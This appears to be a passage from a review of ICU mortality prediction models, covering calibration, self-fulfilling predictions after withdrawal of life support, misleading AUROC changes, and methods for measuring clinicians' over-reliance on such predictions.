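Calibration can fail even when the patients stay the same. APACHE II and SAPS II use the worst values recorded over a day, and more frequent measurements are more likely to catch an extreme one. *A Clinician's Guide to Understanding Bias in Critical Clinical Prediction Models* (Matos, Gallifant and colleagues) describes a Finnish experiment in which more frequent monitoring and blood tests raised both scores and the predicted probability of death, with no matching rise in mortality. A hospital that installs new monitors could therefore make its predictions worse without changing the model. Using the model can also change its calibration, if doctors treat patients differently because of its predictions.

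A unit would therefore need to keep comparing predictions with outcomes and updating the model. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, the risk models of the American Society of Thoracic Surgeons are already re-estimated periodically, and heart surgeons still use them partly because of this attention to calibration.

### Subgroups and uncertainty

Good calibration across a whole unit can hide errors that cancel out between groups of patients. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 50% risk of death, and 40 of 100 die in one group and 60 of 100 in the other. The prediction matches the overall death rate, but it is 10 percentage points too high for the first group and 10 too low for the second.

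Matos and colleagues report such a pattern for SOFA, which tended to overestimate the risk of death in hospital for Black patients and underestimate it for White patients. Some American plans for rationing intensive care in a crisis used predicted mortality to set priorities, so this error could have given Black patients lower priority. ProVent may have a similar problem with surgery. Surgical patients in Vienna had about 0.6 times the odds of death of other patients, but the original score doesn't account for surgery, so the same score could be too pessimistic for a surgical patient and too optimistic for a medical one. Checking subgroups requires larger studies than checking overall accuracy because each group contains fewer patients.

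A small sample is also a reason to give a range with each prediction. For a score of 4 or 5, "between about 77% and 100%" would have been a more accurate summary of Carson and colleagues' results than "100%". Even that range covers only the chance variation in a sample from their hospitals, not the added uncertainty of using the score in another country.

Such ranges can help a family decide whether to wait before making a decision about life support. The family can often learn more in a few days, which is more valuable when the estimate is uncertain and the decision is irreversible. Vickers and colleagues illustrate the argument for ignoring such ranges with two bus routes home, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. A person in a hurry should take the faster one even if the difference is not statistically significant. That reasoning applies when someone must choose now and either mistake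 would do little harm.

### How often researchers check

Many developers of intensive care models still do not report calibration. Lei, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, reviewed 84 studies, 57 of them set in intensive care. Only 46 (55%) assessed calibration, and 12 of those relied on the Hosmer-Lemeshow test alone. Twenty-six studies reported decision curves, and 18 tested a model on outside data.

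A larger review by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found that researchers had tested only 84 of 572 machine-learned models at a new hospital. In those tests, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.037. The reviewers warn that the AUROC may not reveal serious failures, and cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in which AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the predictions scored worse than making none on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

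Reviewers sometimes overlook calibration as well. *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients* (Bakos, Szabó and colleagues, 2026) set out to collect 13 performance measures from 26 studies of when to remove a breathing tube, but none of the 13 measures calibration.

Models already in clinical use have no better record. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, examined 56 such models from all areas of medicine. Developers had assessed calibration for 32%, tested 27% on outside data, and updated 13% after putting them into use.

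## Can acting on a prediction of death make it come true?

Acting on a prediction of death can make it come true. If a high predicted risk leads doctors and a family to stop life support, the patient usually dies, and the death then counts as a correct prediction. A model can therefore appear more accurate after a hospital adopts it even though more patients are dying. The clearest demonstration of this is mathematical, and the clinical evidence comes mostly from doctors' own forecasts after brain injury rather than from models in use.

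### How a mistake disappears

Suppose a model gives the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia an 85% risk of dying within 90 days. Her husband and her doctors agree on comfort care, staff stop the ventilator, and she dies that evening. The hospital records her as a high-risk patient who died, just as it would a patient who would have died even on full treatment. Nobody can find out whether she was one of the 15 in 100 who would have lived.

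If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, treatment continues and the patient's death reveals the error. A wrong prediction of death stays hidden if clinicians withdraw treatment because of it, since the patient then dies as predicted. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) points out that these hidden errors then enter the data developers use to build the next algorithm.

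Acting on a doctor's own prediction of death can already make it come true. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on severe brain injury, cites several studies in which doctors' decisions to limit treatment closely followed their belief that the patient was unlikely to survive, for example that the chance of survival was below 10%. Up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to limit treatment.

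Clinicians can discover that a prognosis was too pessimistic only if they treat the patient anyway. Rußwurm (2025), in *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine*, cites a study of intensive care patients with obstructive lung disease in which clinicians predicted 10% survival and 40% survived. If the clinicians had withheld treatment, many of the survivors would have died, and the 10% estimate might have looked about right.

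### Withdrawal in the training data

The problem can begin before anyone uses a model, because its training records include deaths after treatment was withdrawn. In the invented example below, 60 of 100 similar patients would die within 90 days if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw treatment from the 40 who look sickest.

| | Patients | Would die if treatment continued | Deaths in the records |
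|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment withdrawn | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Treatment continued | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 70 |

A model fitted to these records will give such patients a 70% risk of death. It will also pass a calibration test at the same hospital, because 70 of every 100 such patients there die. But a family deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the risk if treatment continues, which is 60%.

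Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, found this kind of pessimism in real data from 1,254 people at two American centres who were in a coma after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest. One model counted everyone who died after treatment was withdrawn as a patient who had failed to wake. Another used these patients' data only up to the withdrawal and treated what would have happened next as unknown, a method called censoring. The first model's predictions were systematically more pessimistic for patients whose doctors were likely to withdraw treatment.

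Withdrawal also depends on factors other than how ill a patient is. Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, reviewed 81 studies of severe brain injury. Each additional year of age typically raised the risk of withdrawal by 2 to 6%. In one study, younger adults met more of the criteria for a poor prognosis than people over 65, yet their doctors waited longer before withdrawing treatment. Most of the studies that examined race found more withdrawal among White patients. Withdrawal also varied between hospitals and between individual doctors.

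A model trained on such records may assign an older patient a higher risk partly because doctors stop treating older patients sooner. ProVent's weight for age may partly reflect these decisions to stop treatment, but it is not possible to tell how much from the weight alone.

A decision about a tracheostomy can also help make a prediction of death come true. In *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients*, patients with a poor prognosis who died after withdrawal of life support had more often been on a ventilator without a tracheostomy. The researchers suspect that this made withdrawal easier and so biased the results towards bad outcomes. If doctors delay a tracheostomy because a model predicts death, they may make later withdrawal more likely without intending to.

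### How many might have lived?

Nobody can observe what would have happened to patients after doctors withdrew treatment, so researchers have estimated it in two ways.

One way to estimate whether patients would have recovered with continued treatment is to ask experts. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, had 38 specialists review 1,431 deaths at one hospital. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of these patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, in some cases perhaps after doctors had withheld some treatment. Groups of three or four specialists reviewed each case, including brain scans, and each specialist estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

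The specialists' median estimate of the chance of recovery was below 1%. The study's headline result makes recovery sound likelier, because it counts the 64% of cases in which at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more. All the reviewers of a case put it that high in only 16% of cases, and at least one put it at 10% or more in 14%. The specialists may also have been too pessimistic, since they had learned from patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn. However, when the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the specialists, the specialists recognised that these patients' prospects were good.

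The other way is to find similar patients who stayed on treatment. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, did this for people with traumatic brain injury. According to Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024), they drew on 1,392 patients at 18 American trauma centres. Of 90 patients who had died after withdrawal, they matched 80 to patients with a similar probability of withdrawal who had stayed on treatment. They had six-month results for 56 of the matched patients, 31 of whom had died. More than 30% of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of the 56, had regained at least partial independence.

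Recovery can also come late. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a study from a hospital group in Pittsburgh that followed patients for two years. More than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months were at least partly independent by two years. Patients who recover well often do not follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury, but doctors often withdraw treatment within three days.

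UPMC's press statement (2026) goes further and suggests that more than one in three patients could have reached partial independence if their care had continued. That holds only if the matched patients were alike, but families and doctors may have continued treatment because of something no database records, such as a brief response at the bedside. Patients with pneumonia or failing lungs also differ from those with brain injuries, so none of these figures applies to the woman on day 14.

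Elmer and colleagues note that a surrogate can properly choose to withdraw life support even when recovery is possible, if the patient would not have accepted the likely outcome. *Bias in research on neuroprognostication*, from the Dutch university hospital Radboudumc, makes a similar point. Clinicians there regard some self-fulfilling predictions as unavoidable, since the alternative is to keep some people alive in conditions they would never have wanted. This is a good defence of individual decisions, but it does not fix the data, in which a death that respected a patient's wishes looks the same as one that the disease made inevitable.

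### More deaths and a higher AUROC

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model will keep its good reputation. They use two definitions:

- A model is harmful to a group of patients if that group's outcomes are worse when doctors follow the model than they were before.
- A model is self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors follow it.

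This invented example meets both. A hospital treats two groups of 100 patients each, and 30 die in group A and 60 in group B. A model trained on these results flags everyone in group B as high-risk. Doctors stop treating patients in group B, and 95 of the next 100 die. Nothing changes for group A.

For a model that only flags patients or leaves them unflagged, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint shows:

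AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

| | Before doctors use the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in group A | 30 | 30 |
| Deaths in group B | 60 | 95 |
| All deaths | 90 | 125 |
| Sensitivity | 60/90 = 67% | 95/125 = 76% |
| Specificity | 70/110 = 64% | 70/75 = 93% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Thirty-five more people die, and the AUROC rises from mediocre to very good even though the model has not changed. Group B already had worse outcomes, and stopping treatment widened the gap between the groups, which made them easier to tell apart.

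The rise does not depend on the numbers chosen here. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment never does harm, and doctors who used to give it to everyone stop giving it to the high-risk group, the AUROC cannot fall. This is true however well the model performed on old records, so testing it at another hospital beforehand gives no protection. In their simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC without treatment effects as extreme as that of stopping a ventilator.

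Their definition of "self-fulfilling" is broader than the usual one because it also covers models that help patients. Suppose a hospital that could treat nobody acquires a few machines and uses them to treat low-risk patients, who then do better. The gap in outcomes between low-risk and high-risk patients widens and the AUROC rises, but this time because fewer people die.

### What stable calibration means

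A calibration check would have caught the harm in group B, where the model predicted a 60% risk and 95% died. van Amsterdam and colleagues' second theorem explains why. For any group of patients, the change in risk after a hospital adopts a model is a product of two terms:

change in risk = (change in treatment) × (effect of treatment on risk)

Treatment counts as 1 if patients receive it and 0 if they do not, so the change in treatment for group B is 0 − 1 = −1. Treatment lowers the risk from 95% to 60%, an effect of −0.35. The change in risk is the product of these two numbers, (−1) × (−0.35) = 0.35, or a rise of 35 percentage points. The product is zero only if doctors treat the group as before or the treatment does not affect the outcome. A model that was calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated in use has therefore changed no treatment that mattered to that outcome.

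The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong for intensive care, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If doctors stop a burdensome treatment that was not prolonging anyone's life, mortality stays the same and the model stays calibrated, but the patients suffer less.

If the hospital refits the model to the new results, the warning will disappear. The model will predict a 95% risk of death for group B, 95% of the group will continue to die without treatment, and the calibration will look excellent.

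### Helpful models that seem to fail

A model can also become less accurate because it saves lives. Suppose the same two groups start out with 30 and 60 deaths, but doctors respond to the flag by giving group B an effective new treatment, and its deaths fall to 40. The two groups' death counts are now closer, so the AUROC drops from 0.65 to 0.55. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might withdraw a model that had prevented 20 deaths.

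*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the clinical example of a model that warns that a patient with a severe infection will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Effective treatment therefore makes the model appear less accurate.

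A change in AUROC can therefore mean opposite things, depending on what doctors did before and how they use the prediction. The table restates van Amsterdam and colleagues' results.

| Treatment before the model | What doctors do with the prediction | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Stop treating high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Stop treating low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
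| No one | Start treating high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Start treating low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |

These results assume that the model has a single yes-or-no input, that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, that they now follow the threshold without exception, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Intensive care units meet almost none of these conditions. ProVent has several inputs, and doctors already withdraw treatment from some patients and continue it for others, and can ignore a score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work, so a hospital cannot use the table to tell whether its own model is harming patients. The assumptions matter less for the warning that AUROC can rise while more patients die, because one valid example is enough to prove it.

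### When the model learns from its own effects

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe what can happen over several rounds of retraining. Their hypothetical example concerns extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because ECMO is scarce and risky, a hospital decides not to offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival.

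1. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant.
2. From 2020 to 2025, the hospital therefore denies ECMO to such patients, and they die.
3. Developers retrain the model on those years. It now gives similar patients a 0% chance, and the hospital goes on excluding them.

The first prediction may have been accurate. If ECMO improved after 2020, these patients might have benefited, but the hospital would have no results to show this. De-Arteaga and Elmer (2022), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, list this among the ways that predictions become self-fulfilling, since medicine can advance after a decision that was correct when it was made. They also warn that doctors' and models' pessimistic predictions can reinforce each other, with each treated as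 evidence for the other.

A rigid rule causes the loop in this example. A doctor who was free to disagree with the model would sometimes offer ECMO anyway, and data from the patients who survived would correct the model's next version.

### Predicting the outcome of each option

The most direct remedy is to change what the model predicts. As with the timing of a tracheostomy, a single predicted risk does not show the effect of treatment. A family considering withdrawing treatment needs to know the risk of death if full treatment continues. Developers can try to estimate this through prediction under intervention.

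Randomised trials would give the best data, but it would be unethical to withdraw treatment from patients at random. Developers therefore have to use old records and correct for how doctors chose which patients to keep treating. One method, inverse probability weighting, gives extra weight to patients who stayed on treatment when most similar patients did not. If doctors withdrew treatment from 75% of similar patients, each of the remaining 25% counts four times, so that they also represent the patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

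In *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025) tested several methods on simulated patients with brain injuries. When withdrawal of treatment depended on recorded characteristics that also affected recovery, such as age and severity of injury, only weighting gave unbiased results. When it depended on something unrecorded, none of them did. Unrecorded reasons are common in real intensive care units, including the patient's wishes and how the patient looks from day to day.

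Weighting also requires that some patients of each kind stayed on treatment. Sanders and colleagues found no match for 10 of their 90 patients, and the oldest and most severely injured patients all died within a week, so the records hold almost no evidence of what longer treatment would have achieved for people like them. Studies from countries where the law forbids withdrawal, or where doctors avoid it, can partly fill this gap. But Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors there may still treat less intensively when they expect a bad outcome.

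### Giving less weight to some deaths

In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI could help to settle disputes over whether further treatment is futile, if it is regulated and people make the final decision. They accept that self-fulfilling predictions are a danger, and that widespread use of AI could make it worse. They propose giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. They argue that AI's predictions might then be no more self-fulfilling than doctors' predictions already are.

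The difficulty is in choosing the weight. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 patients would have died on continued treatment.

| Weight given to the 40 patients whose treatment doctors withdrew | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|
| Full | 70% |
| Half | 62.5% |
| None | 50% |

Giving these patients full weight makes the model too pessimistic, but leaving them out makes it too optimistic because they were sicker than the rest. A weight of 0.375 would give exactly 60%, but developers could choose it only if they already knew the answer. They would also need to know which outcomes had been influenced, and hospital records often omit the reason treatment stopped.

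Prince and colleagues also suggest that AI should be at least more accurate than doctors before anyone relies on it in these disputes. Hospitals would have to measure that accuracy carefully, because a model that had merely learned when doctors tend to withdraw treatment would predict deaths very well and seem to meet this standard.

### Time-limited trials of treatment

Doctors can also test a pessimistic prediction with a time-limited trial, which is a way of treating one patient rather than a research study. The team and the patient or surrogate agree to give full treatment for a set period and to look for specific signs of improvement, such as coming off blood-pressure drugs or having the breathing tube removed. They then meet again to decide whether to continue or change to comfort care.

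The approach suits uncertain predictions because a patient who responds to treatment can prove the model wrong. But a trial that ends before recovery would normally show also produces a self-fulfilling prediction. Most experts suggest a trial of about seven days, though Rußwurm found no strong evidence for any particular duration. In people over 80, prognosis became more certain until day 7 but not after that, with about 30% uncertainty remaining. Seven days could be too short for severe brain injury, because patients who do well may take almost two weeks to follow commands.

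Rußwurm found only one prospective study of the effects of time-limited trials. It compared 113 patients treated before staff at three Californian hospitals were trained in these trials with 96 treated afterwards. Discussions with families rose from 60% to 96% of cases, and discussions in which staff asked about the patient's values rose from 46% to 98%. The average stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days. Mortality was 58.4% before the training and 58.3% after, and the researchers concluded from this that the trials had correctly identified patients who would not benefit from more treatment.

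The study is too small to support that conclusion. With groups of this size, it could miss a rise or fall in mortality of about 13 percentage points by chance. The improvement in communication is much more convincing and a good reason to use time-limited trials, even if their effect on survival is unknown.

### Monitoring treatment and survival

A hospital that adopts a model should track what happens to patients as well as the model's accuracy. In the example with groups A and B, the AUROC looked reassuring, but tracking treatment and deaths would have revealed the harm. The share of group B receiving treatment fell from 100% to zero, and total deaths rose from 90 to 125. For a model that predicts death on a ventilator, the unit could record how often and how early doctors limit treatment at each level of predicted risk, and how many patients survive, including those who stayed on treatment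 despite a high score.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that the American and European medicines agencies focus mostly on predictive performance in their guidance on monitoring AI after approval. Balcarcel and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how the treatments that follow a prediction might affect the model's later performance.

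Comparing deaths before and after adoption has limits too, because new drugs, different patients or a bad flu season can also change survival. Researchers can avoid most of these other influences by randomly assigning units to use the model or not. Even then, they would need to record when and why life support was withdrawn from each patient.

A trial of two heart-rhythm drugs after cardiac arrest illustrates the problem. *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article* (Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a reanalysis of the trial. Among patients who reached hospital, about 94% of those whose doctors withdrew treatment died, compared with 28% of the others. Doctors also withdrew treatment more often from patients given the drugs (14% and 14.5%) than from those given placebo (10.8%), although staff did not know who had received what. Under other assumptions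 about how patients would have fared if treatment had continued, the drugs appeared more effective than in the original analysis.

A trial of a mortality model should count deaths that follow the withdrawal of life support, because withdrawal is one of the main ways the model could affect survival. In a drug trial, by contrast, these withdrawals obscure the effect that researchers want to measure. But a count of deaths alone would not distinguish patients who would have refused further treatment from those who would have accepted it and lost a chance of survival.

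## How is over-reliance on a prediction measured?

To tell whether a clinician relies too much on a prediction, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing it and how accurate the prediction was for similar patients. The first opinion is easy to record, but accuracy is harder to judge because one patient's survival does not show that a predicted 70% risk of death was wrong. Many studies of clinicians using AI have used simpler measures, such as how often the two agree, which reveal little about over-reliance. A registered trial is giving intensive care clinicians the ProVent 14 score for their own patients, but it has no results yet and its main outcome cannot detect over-reliance.

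### Two kinds of error

Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, can lead to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring software, quotes the standard definition, in which a commission error means following wrong advice and an omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A doctor who recommends comfort care because a model has wrongly predicted death makes a commission error. Overlooking a patient's decline because the model still shows a low risk is an omission error.

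An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. There is no wrong advice to compare the person's decision with, so researchers look for these errors by comparing people who have the software with people who do not. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to give an alert than when they had no software.

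Over-reliance means giving a prediction more weight than its accuracy for that patient warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less. Over-reliance is broader than bias, because a doctor can reason soundly from misleading information and still over-rely on a prediction. For example, a doctor in Vienna who trusted ProVent's published American death rates would have given high scores too much weight for this reason.

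### Why agreement proves little

Suppose a model gives the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia an 80% risk of dying within 90 days, and her doctor then tells her husband that the risk is about 80%. The doctor may have copied the model or already reached the same figure independently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes the general point that, without a record of someone's judgement before they see the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on it or would have given the same answer anyway.

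Agreement with the advice is still the most common measure. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 18 studies that recorded what participants did with the advice, of which eight measured agreement and only two measured agreement with wrong advice. Questionnaires about trust are no substitute for recording what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may trust a system because it happens to agree with them, or follow one they distrust because they have to.

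Accepting wrong advice can still be reasonable. If a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, a clinician is right in 70, and nothing shows which 10 cases the tool got wrong, the clinician does best by following the tool every time. The clinician will then accept wrong advice 10 times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines over-reliance using only cases where the person and the AI disagree. A person over-relies if they follow the AI in those cases more often than an ideally rational person with the same information would.

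Guo and colleagues also distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. In their reanalysis of an experiment with law-school admission questions, participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this did little harm. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If the same is true in intensive care, showing doctors which patients a model tends to misjudge would help more than urging them to be more sceptical of it in general.

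### When there is a right answer

Researchers can measure reliance most directly when they can check the answer, such as whether a scan shows cancer. The usual experiment has three steps:

1. The clinician judges each case alone.
2. The clinician sees the advice, which the researchers have made correct for some cases and wrong for others.
3. The clinician gives a final answer.

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of 22 studies of reliance recorded participants' judgements before and after they saw the advice, but 20 of the 22 used lay people or other novices.

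*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that only cases where the first judgement differs from the advice are informative. For example, if a doctor reads 100 scans and at first disagrees with the software on 40 of them, only those 40 cases are informative.

| First judgement and advice | Doctor switches to the advice | Doctor keeps the first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor correct, advice wrong | 8 (over-reliance) | 12 |
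| Doctor wrong, advice correct | 15 | 5 (under-reliance) |

The doctor kept 12 of 20 correct judgements against wrong advice, or 60%, which researchers call relative self-reliance. The doctor also corrected 15 of 20 mistakes after correct advice, or 75%, which they call relative AI reliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* uses both measures with dermatologists. The doctor gets seven more scans right with the software than without it, but that net gain doesn't show the eight correct judgements the doctor gave up. The doctor's final answers match the software's on 83 scans, but the doctor changed an answer to match it on only 23 of them.

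Asking for a first judgement may protect people from over-reliance, because it makes them think before they see the advice. In a busy unit, however, the score may be on the screen before the doctor has formed a view. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting re-arrest that compared asking for a judgement before showing the prediction with showing the prediction first. It found no clear difference in accuracy, but its participants were online workers, not clinicians.

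Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, left more time between the two judgements. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task with AI advice at least two weeks later. They counted a case as automation bias when an expert's first estimate was correct but the second, made after wrong advice, was not. But people seldom give exactly the same estimate twice, so some of these answers might have changed without the advice. A control group that repeated the task without advice would show how many.

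### Why prognosis is harder

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a 70% risk of death, about 30 of them will survive. A researcher who counted each survivor as a wrong prediction would label doctors over-reliant for believing an accurate model. The prediction can be wrong only about a group of patients, for example if 45% of them die rather than 70%.

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true death rate of 60% from one of 45%, a researcher would need outcomes for about 85 patients who were alike in everything the clinician knew about them. There are fewer such patients when the clinician knows more about each one.

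One way to measure over-reliance is to judge decisions against a guideline. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* checked whether British general practitioners' referrals matched national guidance before and after they saw a risk score. This would not work for life support, because the right decision depends on what the patient would accept. Researchers can instead start with a well-calibrated model and deliberately change some of its predictions, for example by showing 80% for patients whose risk is close to 50%. They then know the size and direction of the error without waiting for patients' outcomes.

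### The weight of advice

For estimates on a scale, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which gives how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a clinician puts a patient's risk of death at 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and changes the estimate to 70%. The weight is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75. Whether the change made the estimate more accurate depends on how many such patients die.

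| Patients like this who die | Error of the first estimate | Error of the final estimate | Weight that would have been exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points too low | 10 points too high | 0.5 |
| 45% | 5 points too low | 25 points too high | 0.125 |

The clinician gave the prediction too much weight in both cases, but still ended up closer to the truth in the first. Moving from 40% to 70% improves the estimate whenever the true death rate is above 55%, the midpoint. A study that reports only the weight cannot show whether the change helped or harmed the estimate. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) measured the weight that 283 palliative care clinicians gave to survival predictions. They acknowledge that their results do not show the best way to combine a clinician's judgement with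 advice.

Researchers often use a weight of 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates, as a benchmark. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), averaging gives the best accuracy if the adviser is drawn at random from the same population as the person advised. Most people give advice a weight below 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32 for advisers who seemed poor, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.48 for those who seemed good.

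The benchmark does not apply well to a mortality model. A doctor and ProVent both use age and dialysis, so they probably make some of the same errors, and they are not equally accurate for every patient. The Philadelphia physicians described earlier predicted death much more accurately when they were confident, so a sensible doctor would give a model little weight for some patients and a lot for others.

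The formula also breaks down when the first estimate is close to the advice, and it divides by zero when the two are equal. A clinician who goes from 79% to 75% after seeing 80% gets a weight of −4, although the estimate barely moved. Bruun and colleagues left out cases where the first estimate equalled the advice and capped weights at 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that such trimming can hide the true size of the effect. A mean weight can also mislead, because 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone compromises or one in which half copy the model and half ignore it.

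### What a sound study needs

To measure over-reliance, a study must show each clinician enough predictions that are known to be wrong. Bruun and colleagues used five patient summaries. If a model were wrong about one patient in five, each clinician would see only one error, which is too few to distinguish someone who habitually copies the model from someone who did so once. Raising the error rate would produce more errors, but clinicians may stop trusting a tool that is often wrong. If the tool were wrong one time in ten, each clinician would have to review 200 patients to see 20 errors.

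Researchers should also record decisions, because the size of a change in an estimate does not show whether the decision changed. If the threshold for a decision is 70%, a doctor who moves from 68% to 71% after seeing a prediction of 80% crosses it with a weight of only 0.25. Another who moves from 20% to 50% after seeing 60% has a weight of 0.75 but remains below the threshold. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, asked 157 GPs for both risk estimates and referral decisions. After seeing a risk score, the GPs changed how inclined they were to refer in 26% of cases, but reversed the decision in only 3%.

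Workload also affects over-reliance. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are multitasking, and at the end of a shift. None of these conditions applies to a volunteer reviewing one case on a quiet afternoon. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of their images and found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but did make the resulting errors larger.

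### Vignettes, simulations and live studies

A vignette is a written description of a patient. Researchers can give the same vignettes to hundreds of clinicians without wrong predictions harming anyone. They can also change one detail at a time, as Bruun and colleagues did by telling some clinicians that the advice came from an algorithm and others that identical advice came from a colleague. This makes vignettes good for finding out what changes a clinician's estimate. But the clinician can't examine the patient and doesn't have to face the family. Bruun and colleagues' summaries also left out how fast the patient was declining, which might have made clinicians more willing to accept advice than they would be at the bedside.

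Simulation adds some realism, such as interruptions or an actor playing a relative, without letting wrong predictions harm patients. For a mortality model, it could show whether a wrong prediction changes what a doctor tells a family. Researchers would have to measure this rather than rely on doctors' own accounts. Pálfi and colleagues describe a study in which 15 GPs consulted with actors, and the experienced GPs said they ignored an algorithm that contradicted them. In Pálfi and colleagues' own experiment, with other GPs, the algorithm's influence did not diminish substantially when it conflicted with the GP's judgement.

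Live studies involve real patients, workloads and consequences, and can reveal errors that do not appear in prepared cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Researchers cannot ethically show clinicians false predictions about living patients, so they have to find the model's errors afterwards by identifying groups of patients whose outcomes it predicted badly. They can still randomise who sees a prediction. If no clinician sees it, the study measures only accuracy. Syfrah lists one such study, which compares intensive care clinicians' forecasts of circulatory failure with those of published models.

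### What the ProVent 14 trial can reveal

*Prognostic Estimates Among ICU Clinicians*, the trial mentioned earlier, is a live study at two hospitals in Illinois and one in North Carolina. It randomises clinicians to make a prognosis with or without a ProVent 14 score. Doctors, nurses and advanced practice providers can take part. The trial excludes patients who are already moving to comfort care or whose breathing failed because of a neuromuscular disease. Each clinician estimates the patient's risk of death within a year as a percentage, and those in the ProVent group also receive an explanation of the score.

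The main outcome is the AUROC of these estimates, which will show whether clinicians with the score rank patients better, but not whether they rely on it too much. Judging by earlier tests of ProVent 14, clinicians who always copied the score would have an AUROC of about 0.71 to 0.78. Physicians in the studies described earlier had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.76 without it, so copying the score could look like an improvement. The AUROC also would not change if the score led every clinician to raise every estimate by 10 points.

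The trial may also be too small to show even whether accuracy differs between the groups. If each of the 238 clinicians assesses one patient and half of the patients die, the margin of error for the difference will be about 0.12 in either direction, which is larger than most plausible benefits. Self-fulfilling predictions could also inflate measured accuracy if clinicians who see a high predicted risk recommend comfort care as a result.

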